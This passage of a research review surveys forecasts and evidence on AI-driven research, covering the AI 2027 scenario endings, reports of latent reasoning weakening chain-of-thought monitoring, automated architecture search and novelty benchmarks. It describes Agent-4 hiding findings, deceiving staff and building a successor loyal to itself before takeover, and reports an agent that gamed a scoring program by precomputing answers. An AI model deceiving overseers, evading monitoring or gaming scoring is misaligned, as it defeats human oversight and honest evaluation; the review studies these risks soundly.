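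Unlike latent reasoning, this would clearly be a paradigm change, because tuning can't turn trained weights into a program. It is also the least supported invention in the scenario. The authors acknowledge that by this point they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best people, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They chose interpretability partly because it needs a lot of thought and relatively little computing power, which suits a company with 300,000 automated researchers and too few chips.

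The new paradigm also gives Agent-4 a way to pass on its own aims. It is instructed to align Agent-5 with OpenBrain's written rules, but builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4 and gain power for it, and tells people that the research is too complicated for them to follow. By 2030 the AI systems control the economy and the armed forces, and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

### The ending with readable reasoning

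In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down and investigate. Staff first lock the shared memory bank, so half a million copies of Agent-4 can no longer exchange vectors and have to message each other in English. The alignment team also questions isolated copies about their past research, and the copies contradict one another. The team concludes that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and hidden its findings, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

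OpenBrain next trains a model called Safer-1 to reason in English, without rewarding it for making its reasoning look nice. Safer-1 accelerates research only 20-fold, while Agent-4 could accelerate it 70-fold by then. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training environment is largely the same. But people can follow its thinking, so it cannot plot much without being noticed, and the team can see how its goals differ from the intended ones. By comparing its actual and intended goals over many training runs, the team designs a better training method for a successor, Safer-2.

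In *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, the return to readable reasoning doesn't last. People initially trust the readable system only as a controlled researcher. Once Safer-2 seems aligned, it helps build Safer-3, which has a multiplier of 200 and goes back to an advanced architecture like Agent-4's. People can't read Safer-3's reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and from then on each model is supposed to oversee the next. It is doubtful that this chain of oversight would hold, and the scenario does not present this ending as a plan.

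In the AXRP interview, Lifland describes this branch as a switch to a safer paradigm of AI development. He also says the team tried to write a good ending for a world in which alignment takes much longer than two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic because the political assumptions became too demanding. In the published version, OpenBrain has too little time to be sure that its fixes work, and people are lucky that they do.

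### New methods in other scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had described a similar course in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated AI researchers by about 2027, which would then compress a decade or more of algorithmic progress into roughly a year. He expected the first human-level systems to have architectures descended from today's, and the superintelligent systems that followed to have alien architectures designed by earlier AI systems. He also expected the later systems to stop reasoning in writing because reasoning in internal states would be more efficient.

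Aschenbrenner makes this contrast to argue that alignment methods for the first group will not be enough for the second. He says little about the new designs. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an assessment from mid-2026, leaves open his forecast of automated researchers by 2027, on the grounds that coding agents were strong but nobody had yet shown an AI doing research from beginning to end without human help.

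Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) is a short story by an AI safety researcher. In this story too, a company's model takes over much of the work on its own successors and ends up thinking in a form its developers can't read. Here the change mainly explains how a model could form hostile plans without its developers noticing.

Other forecasters expect no such invention in the near term. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of advanced systems is. In "The Plateau", a shortage of data holds back progress by 2026, and agents learn to game the automated systems that check their work. This is roughly what would happen in *AI 2027* if OpenBrain tried IDA with poor judges. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a more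 sceptical forecaster expects that by the end of 2027 most people will think language models are reaching a plateau. In that forecast, the models still write out their reasoning in text, and a search is under way for another kind of AI to replace them.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, released another scenario, *AI 2040*, named after the year in which superintelligence arrives in the story. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and the project thinks superintelligence would otherwise come in about 2030. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree in the scenario on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, which gives researchers about a decade to work on alignment.

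In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the most important new method is a safety technique. By 2038, researchers can set an AI system's goals by editing its code or weights directly, instead of training it and hoping it learns the right ones. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gains a similar ability and secretly uses it on its own successor, whereas in *Plan A* the advance comes slowly enough for people to share in it.

One worry about such a ban is that a secret project might find a brain-like architecture that needs far less computing power. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points to the scenario's model of technical progress and argues that sudden architectural leaps of this kind have been rare. Its writer would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to go into the search. There may be no such reason under a ban, but there is in *AI 2027*, where hundreds of thousands of automated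 researchers are looking for better methods.

### How events have compared so far

On 1 September 2026, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Leading models had until then reasoned in written English, according to *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was accurate, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

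Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the technique "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it chooses a token. If a model had 60 layers and ran all of them eight times, it could perform 480 layers' worth of steps before writing anything. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the model passes a vector from one token to the next and can do so indefinitely. A looped transformer still has to write a token after its last loop, so a monitor has some text to read, but more of the reasoning may happen between tokens.

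By early December 2026, that news report was still the best evidence on whether any leading model had adopted latent reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wrote on 5 December that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer. If the report is right, a leading company adopted a limited form of latent reasoning about half a year earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast for the full form. It also seems to have done so at a much earlier stage of automation than in the story, and with an idea that human researchers had published years before.

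Models may also come to rely less on written reasoning without any change of architecture. draganover compares base models, which have only been pretrained, and finds that those better at predicting text tend to become finished models that can do more without a written chain of thought. Ordinary improvements would then gradually weaken monitoring, which is a less dramatic route than any the scenarios depict.

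AI Futures Project has twice checked the other predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities it had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. Scores on a well-known coding test were behind, and so was the speed-up of AI research, mainly because the group had come to think it had overestimated the speed-up at the start. About six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%.

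By these measures the scenario has done well for such a specific forecast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had thought the original timeline too fast, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's predictions looked "scarily close". In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote the final text of *AI 2027*, credits it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. The scenario also put the research speed-up at 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2, but the range was wide and the estimate covered overall progress in capabilities, not just algorithms. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the pace of progress, so it is of little help in judging whether AI systems will invent the kinds of methods they invent in the scenario.

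The authors' timelines have moved back and forth. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were later. During 2025 they moved their dates later still. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

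The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple calculation that gives a similar date. It subtracts one from the speed-up that AI gives to coding and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is now 2, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to about 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from summer 2026 gives spring 2028. The result is sensitive to the doubling time, which is based largely on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity.

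The same update accounts for a delay that earlier versions of the forecasting model ignored. A better algorithm does not help until someone has trained an AI system with it. Including this delay makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The delay should be longest for new architectures, which often need fresh pretraining, and shorter for changes to post-training.

Another criticism is that the scenario makes the steps between models too large. In an online exchange, a commenter who appears to be Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, argued that several companies would keep releasing models rapidly. Each model would then differ less from the last than Agent-4 does from Agent-3. He added that each will also be better aligned than the last if developers do their job right. One of the scenario's authors, apparently Kokotajlo, agreed that the timelines had been somewhat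 too aggressive. But he replied that tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so models could look better with every release while the undetected kinds grew worse.

Events have supported Barak on the pace and spacing of releases. AI Futures Project found that the leading American companies were at most about two months apart, whereas *AI 2027* had depicted a lead of three to nine months. It also found that new models were coming out more often. More frequent releases give researchers more chances to notice a problem before it becomes severe. They offer less protection against changes of design, because a model that is only modestly more capable can still have a new architecture. Astra may be an example, because the change that alarmed safety researchers reportedly arrived in an ordinary product release.

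## Automated search for architectures and training algorithms

Automated searches for better AI methods have been running for about ten years, though on a far smaller scale than in *AI 2027*. Their results give some idea of what a machine finds when it has a design problem, a way to score answers and a budget.

An automated search has four parts. The search space is the set of designs the search can reach. A proposer chooses or writes a candidate from that space, an evaluator scores it, and a selection rule determines which candidates the proposer works from next. When the goal is a better language model, the evaluator usually trains a small model with the new design and measures its loss on text it was not trained on. The cycle repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times.

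### Neural architecture search

The older field of neural architecture search uses ordinary algorithms to propose designs. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) traces its deep-learning version to Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, who used reinforcement learning to train one network to propose others. Some of the proposed networks could compete with human designs, but the search took an enormous amount of computing power. Evolutionary methods instead keep a population of designs, make random changes to good ones and drop the worst. Weight-sharing methods save computing power by training one oversized network and scoring each candidate as a part of it.

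In nearly all of this work, people defined the search space by hand. For example, they might fix the overall shape of an image classifier and let the search choose the filter size in each layer. Such a search can find a good combination of filter sizes, but it can't find attention unless someone has included it as an option. Its results are almost by definition tuning or rearrangement under the technical test for a paradigm change.

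By about 2019, researchers had noticed that choosing designs at random from the same search space was a surprisingly strong baseline. Jeong and colleagues found much the same with newer tools. They had a language model turn one of its own designs into a template with up to 20 slots and up to eight alternatives for each, which allows up to about 10¹⁸ combinations. Given 160 evaluations, random choice and an evolutionary algorithm each won on three of six tasks.

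Changing the search space made far more difference than changing the method for picking designs from it. On a task of classifying tiled images, random search still had an error of 69% after 1,000 evaluations in a very general space built from basic operations. In the language model's space, its error was 11% after 160 evaluations.

### Language models that write the candidates

A language model can write a design as code, so nobody has to list the options in advance. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, starts with a program to improve and a second program that scores it. Language models suggest edits, the scoring program tests the results, and the system saves good and varied versions to use as examples in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It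 also improved job scheduling in data centres and sped up FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention on graphics chips.

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASI-Evolve* that each trial in this kind of work changes only a function or a short stretch of code and is scored almost at once. FlashAttention computes standard attention, so a faster version speeds up a transformer without changing its architecture. METR (2026) notes that it is hard to compare such contributions with the human effort behind similar progress, and that successes are more likely to be reported.

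*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built largely at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that searched directly for new architectures, specifically better forms of linear attention. It started from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention designed by humans. For each token, DeltaNet looks up what its running summary already holds and writes in only a correction.

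One language-model agent in ASI-Arch reads summaries of earlier experiments and a few entries from a library of about 150 notes on research papers, then writes a new design and its code. Other agents reject near-duplicates and faulty code, train the model and analyse the outcome. The system scores each candidate as

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge].

Here Δloss and Δbenchmark are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and test scores, σ is an S-shaped function that limits the credit for very large improvements, and "judge" is a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty. Each new design modifies one of the ten highest-scoring designs so far.

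ASI-Arch trained 1,773 designs with about 20 million parameters each, using around 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), or about 5.6 per design. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 still beat DeltaNet, and then tested five at 1.3 billion. The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet. This 0.97-point gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times that of Mamba2, a strong human design.

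The best model beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 points on the six that had not. Every model also trained on the same amount of text rather than for the same time. The five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. In the time the slowest finalist needed, DeltaNet could have trained on nearly 50% more text. Optimised chip code might close some of this gap, since the agents designed the attention mechanism but did not write such code for it.

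Most of the strong designs run several paths in parallel, such as one for nearby words and another for distant ones, and mix the results with learned gates. Both techniques were already familiar. Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace where the ideas came from. It classified 10.1% of the ideas across all designs as original to the system, but only 6.6% of those in the best 105. The rest came from research papers and lessons from earlier experiments. These are incremental gains within a family of architectures that people had already invented.

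ASI-Evolve, a later system from much the same group, applies the loop to training data and learning algorithms as well. (Its headline architecture result is ASI-Arch's gain of 0.97 points, from the same search.) For learning algorithms, it started from GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. If answer *i* gets the score rᵢ, its advantage is

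Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. One of the evolved algorithms compares answers in pairs instead, so that Aᵢ is the average of tanh(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all the other answers *j*. The function tanh squeezes any difference into the range from −1 to 1.

If one answer in a group of four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The evolved rule gives 0.76 and −0.25, which is the same three-to-one ratio. Whenever all scores are 0 or 1, the evolved rule is GRPO's rule without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by a constant that depends on the group size. Human researchers had already proposed dropping that division in 2025. The evolved algorithm has other new elements, including one that randomly skips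 updates for the most influential tokens, but it is still a revision of GRPO with the same kind of training signal.

In 300 rounds of search with a model of 4 billion parameters, ten candidate algorithms beat GRPO. At 14 billion parameters, three of them clearly beat it across mathematics, coding and the other areas tested. The largest improvement was on a mathematics competition test, where the best candidate scored 80.0% and GRPO scored 67.5%. All the reported scores on that test are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests it has 40 questions, so the 12.5-point gain would be five more correct answers. A gain of 5.04 points on OlympiadBench, a much longer test, is stronger evidence that the algorithm is better.

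Google DeepMind has also found a learning rule without having a language model write it. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a rule represented as a neural network, which takes in an agent's recent experience and produces targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions. Many agents learn to play games using the current rule, and gradient descent then adjusts the rule so that agents using it do better. The resulting rule outperformed human-designed rules on Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search. People still chose the rule's inputs and outputs, but within those limits it did not have to resemble any known formula. Because the rule consists of weights, researchers have to study it by experiment, as they would any other network.

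### Autoresearch and the NanoGPT speedrun

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a very simple version of the loop. A person writes instructions in a text file. An agent then edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for exactly five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the edit and starts again. Garry's List, a blog, describes a series of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 edits. These included changes to the batch size, learning rates and attention windows, all of which are tuning.

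Karpathy said that an agent swarm could do this for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. According to Fortune (2026), he sees a single agent following a single path as a first step, and wants many agents to explore in parallel like a research community.

Unlike autoresearch, the NanoGPT speedrun has a long human record to compare with. In this public contest, people try to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. People, too, made most of their progress here in small steps. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a better software library, account for about 21-fold of the speed-up. Invented ideas contributed a factor of only 1.6, compared with 6.7 for techniques imported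 from elsewhere.

Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four shallow to moderate in depth and classified none of their ideas as invented, although one system found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Four records are too few to show that AI contributions are shallower than human ones, and a random sample of recent human records would look similar.

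Prime Intellect has run agents on a version of the contest scored by training steps instead of time. Entrants may change only the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) and settings such as the learning rate and initial weights. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs in two weeks in spring 2026, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. It relied heavily on methods that people had just posted publicly, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

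In one part of the experiment, every idea had to pass a novelty check before the agents could test it. None of those ideas improved on the baseline.

In August the company repeated the exercise with 18 models, 153 runs and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry by then needed 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in a run of almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Yet Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* found no fundamentally new method in any run. Nearly all the models found the same ideas, and the better ones did better by running careful experiments. They repeated borderline tests, retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. The company could not tell whether the lack of new ideas reflects the models' limits or the contest itself.

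### A hundred experiments in Dublin

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) of University College Dublin made a general-purpose language model the only researcher on a design problem for ten weeks. The model tested about 100 hypotheses and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. It chose the experiments, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People wrote the brief, moved the project from one phase to the next, fixed breakdowns and sometimes redirected the work.

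A vision transformer normally cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate them to one another. In this project, attention could only relate channels, the features that a network detects across the whole image. Most published recipes are for attention between patches, so the agent could not simply copy one.

Each time, the agent changed one thing, trained the model and compared its accuracy with that of the best version so far. If the new version was better, it became the starting point for the next experiment. Otherwise the agent undid the change.

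| Phase | Image benchmark | Changes kept | Accuracy at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 36% | 69.67% → 95.10% |
| 1b, with access to research papers | CIFAR-10 | 38% | 95.10% → 96.59% |
| 2, with a larger model | CIFAR-100 | 32% | 81.34% → 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet | 11% | 77.65% → 77.91% |

The agent's first hypothesis was to add an ordinary neural network after each attention step. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.41 points, about 80% of the total gain of 26.92 points. Standard transformers have such a network in every layer, but the starting design lacked it, and the agent could add it by changing a setting.

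The agent kept four of its first six changes and five of the next seven, but only six of the following 29, and those six gained an average of 0.17 points each. It continued to propose plausible adjustments and did not recognise on its own that this line of work was nearly exhausted.

To get past the plateau, the team gave the agent access to research papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code. They also required it to cite a source for each hypothesis or label the hypothesis as its own extrapolation. The share of hypotheses that involved changing code rather than just settings rose from 5% to 76%. Because the team introduced all three measures together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Most of the agent's new ideas were adaptations of published ones, and Safdar and Saadeldin compare the agent to a well-read research assistant.

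The agent plateaued again in the ImageNet phase, where it kept two of 18 changes. The better one adapted a published method called Linformer. The agent then tried five variations on it, and all failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but each time it tried another small variation. When it finally tried a structurally different change, that also failed, and the team ended the project.

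This was a single run on one problem, with no human researcher's attempt for comparison. It is better evidence of how a search can get stuck than of how often this happens.

### Why these loops favour small steps

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to its keep-or-discard rule, which accepts a new design only if it scores higher than the current one. This method, called greedy hill climbing, can't pass through a worse design on the way to a better one. The search can therefore get stuck on a design that beats similar designs but isn't the best.

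Suppose the current design has a loss of 3.30. On its own, change A raises the loss to 3.31 and change B raises it to 3.32, but the two together would lower it to 3.25. An agent following the rule tries and discards each change separately, and never tests the pair.

New architectures and optimizers are especially likely to suffer from this, because they often need different settings from the old ones. In the spring speedrun, agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents abandoned some promising directions for this reason.

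Testing every combination would take too much compute. A hundred possible changes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing the pairs alone would take more than 12,000 hours of training at 2.5 hours each, the median for a run in Dublin. That is about five times the GPU time of the whole project. A person or model has to guess which combinations are worth trying, and that takes research taste. Claude Fable 5 did this to some extent in the August speedrun. When single changes stopped helping, it began to test pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

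The evaluator can also limit what a search finds. ASI-Arch discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because a loss that low usually means the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. This precaution is sensible, but it would also discard a real breakthrough of that size.

Some of the caution in Dublin came from the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it made several safe proposals in a row, even when the instructions allowed another bold one, and it kept returning to a few well-known papers. Changing the loop would not necessarily stop this behavior.

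Safdar and Saadeldin suggest several untested remedies. The agent could sometimes return to an abandoned design or combine two ideas that had failed separately. Every few experiments, it could be required to try a mechanism it had never used, even one that seemed unlikely to work. It could also develop several designs in parallel, so that a new one has time to improve before it is compared with the current best design.

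Other experiments suggest how well these remedies might work. ASI-Arch already keeps a pool of 50 designs and often goes back to older ones. About 78% of the best architectures from the later part of its search had a parent from the first 900 experiments, but its best designs were still mostly combinations of known parts. Prime Intellect's novelty check, which resembles the rule about untried mechanisms, produced no improvement, although newer models or more attempts per idea might do better.

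There is better evidence for combining two kinds of search. Jeong and colleagues let a language model propose designs until it stopped making progress, then gave its best design to an evolutionary algorithm that recombined the parts. Over ten repetitions, this second stage significantly improved the results on three of six tasks. On one of them, predicting the outcome of chess games, the average error fell from 36.6% to 34.6%. Better loops can get more out of known ingredients, but so far these experiments offer much less reason to think that a better loop alone would lead to a new paradigm.

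### From small tests to leading models

Even a good new design has to keep its advantage in much larger models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Xu and colleagues report training ASI-Arch's finalists, which have 1.3 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens, or about 10²⁰ operations. *ASI-Evolve* gives 100 billion tokens for what appear to be the same models, which would take nearly 10²¹ operations. Leading models take more than 10²⁵, at least 10,000 times as much as either figure.

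Many of the improvements persist over the range researchers have tested, but some do not. About 70% of the ASI-Arch designs retested at 340 million parameters still came out ahead, as did all five at 1.3 billion, although the weakest led DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. In Dublin, several choices reversed when the agent moved to a larger model and a harder benchmark. Turning off Mixup, a technique that blends training images, had raised accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. The agent carried over its old settings and needed several experiments to relearn them. Model size and benchmark changed together, so either could have caused the reversals.

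A search that tests candidates at a single small size could also discard the most valuable new designs, which are those whose advantage grows with computing power, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. At a small size, such a design may look no better than a trick that saves the same modest percentage at every scale, or may even look worse. Comparing each candidate at several sizes would help reveal whether its advantage grows, but it would take far more computing power, and the need for large experiments may limit how much automated research can speed up progress.

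Methods from small contests can nevertheless reach leading models. Muon, an optimizer that evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it, first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models. METR rates Muon a breakthrough, but people rather than AI agents invented it. Prime Intellect doubts that the methods its own agents found in the contest would scale as Muon did.

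Automated search has also sped up the training of a leading model, though not by finding a new architecture. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The routine does the same calculation faster, so it does not change how the trained model works. Companies now publish few details of their designs, so it is harder to establish whether any leading model contains an architecture or learning algorithm discovered by automated search.

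## Tests of whether research agents have new ideas

The automated searches in Shanghai, in Dublin and at Prime Intellect mostly produced combinations of known parts, but they were mainly meant to improve a score. Other researchers have tried to measure originality. Their results depend heavily on what they count as new, and none of their definitions quite matches conceptual novelty, which means a new method, problem or explanation that is more than a combination of known ones.

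### What reviewers thought of early AI research

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford ran the first large comparison of research ideas from human experts and a language model. More than a hundred researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas, reviewed them, or did both. The reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the model, rated its ideas on average as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

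In a 2025 follow-up, the team randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the model's ideas lost far more points than the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. An untested idea may seem original partly because nobody has found its flaws yet.

Sakana AI tested whole papers instead. In 2025 it submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it by prior agreement. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that such a success shows much about research ability, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Conference decisions also depend partly on chance. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees review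 the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Sorting solutions by type

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 engineering tasks from AI development and looked for novelty in their solutions. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the tasks included speeding up a search program, fine-tuning a small model and writing code for graphics chips. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor starting version, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and a program that scored the result. Every model tried every task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

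The team kept the best of every three attempts, leaving 252 solutions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. A solution counted as novel only if its core idea was clearly outside what a competent practitioner would know to try. For example, it might borrow a technique from an unrelated field or treat the task as a different kind of problem. Combining known techniques never counted, however many a solution used, and the team told Claude to choose the less novel category when in doubt.

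Such stacks were the largest category, with 111 solutions (44.0%). People rechecked only the solutions that Opus had marked as novel, and they kept three (1.2% of the total), all of which used familiar components in new ways. In one task, the agent had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits of its weights as possible. The standard method uses gradients to search for the most damaging bits. LongCat-2.0, a Chinese model, instead found a small set of bits in one kind of layer that acted as a bottleneck for the whole network. The other two novel solutions were an unusual circuit for comparing numbers and a video predictor that estimates how things move and warps the last frame accordingly.

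Another 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited the scoring, about five times as many as took a new approach. One task was to calculate, as fast as possible, how many edits separate the two strings in each of a million pairs. A Claude agent worked out how the scoring program generated its random pairs, calculated the answers before the clock started and then looked them up. It got full marks. Li and colleagues never count such tricks as novel, no matter how clever they are.

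The 1.2% figure may be too low. Nobody rechecked the solutions that Opus had put in other categories, so the figure leaves out any novel ones it missed. The sample would also have excluded an original idea if a more conventional attempt by the same model scored slightly higher. The team adds that its findings mainly describe this kind of optimisation and may not extend to more open-ended science.

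### Measuring distance from earlier work

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, expressed novelty as a number. Their benchmark consists of problems from competitions and research that people have solved, though probably not in the best possible way. The novelty of a solution *s* is

N(s) = C(s) · min D(s, h),

where the minimum is over all known solutions *h*. C(s) is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. D(s, h) is the difference in method between the two solutions, which GPT-5 rates from 0 to 4 on six aspects. The team averages these ratings and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. If even the most similar known solution differs by 2 points on average, the novelty is 50.

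A separate measure, performance gain, is the solution's score minus the best known score. Zhang and colleagues call a solution a breakthrough if both its gain and its novelty are high, and a conceptual innovation if it uses a very different method but only matches the best known result.

Zhang and colleagues ran three agent designs on ten of the problems, using DeepSeek-v3.1, a model from 2025. Average novelty was between 47 and 57, but no agent beat the best human result on any problem. The highest novelty score in the main results, 83, went to an attempt at classifying images of cells that scored about 0.1 on performance, compared with 99.8 for the best human solution. Evidently, a method can be far from every known one because it doesn't work. In another experiment, on one problem, novelty also rose when the team made the model's word choice more random. The team therefore considers a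 high novelty score important only if performance is good too.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI-generated ideas with human papers. They generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to mathematics, using five language models and five ways of organising the work. Each idea started from five related papers. They always asked the models for something new, and in one set of instructions they demanded ideas "unlike anything seen before".

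A program then turned every idea and paper into a vector representing its meaning. The distance between two texts is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way and larger for less similar texts. Within a research area, AI ideas were closer together than human papers, with an average distance of 0.554 between two ideas and 0.599 between two papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the five papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

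The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the topics that were most common in the following year's research, while the later human papers covered 36.5%. The AI ideas also tended to resemble papers with fewer citations. GPT-5.4, by far the strongest model in the study, did as well as the human papers on citations, but its ideas were the least varied of all. Letting agents search the literature helped them move further from their starting papers but improved little else.

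Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea with its five starting papers. It found a new method in 90.4% of the ideas but a new research question in only 10.5%. A method counted as new if it was absent from those five papers, so many of the methods were probably familiar to specialists. The figure for questions is more informative, because most ideas lacked a new question even by this weak standard.

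The comparison with later papers may be somewhat unfair to the models. A paper can cite another in passing and be about something quite different, which would raise the human average. Four of the five models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The study covers only ideas, and Si and colleagues found that ideas can look quite different once somebody has tried them.

### Giving an agent a researcher's own question

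Kirgis and colleagues use what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission, including a mark for originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One project was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by editing its weights. The goal of the other was to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy because the data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for graphics chips and full internet access for each project.

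The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 overall and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But they gave the papers 3 out of 4 and 2 out of 4 for originality, and no other mark on either form was higher. They both also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents had problems when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the alarm project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that the model's internal signals could not support a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting with each one it discarded.

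Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs:

- The agents misjudged how good publishable research has to be. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and then presented the negative results as findings.
- They responded uncreatively to flaws in their research design. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and made narrower claims.
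- They backtracked on details but never on the project as a whole. They could have handed the question to a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and rarely did.
- They had a poor sense of their resources. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and the agent on the personality project ended a planned 42 hours of exploration after five.
- They lost track of instructions, including the page limit.

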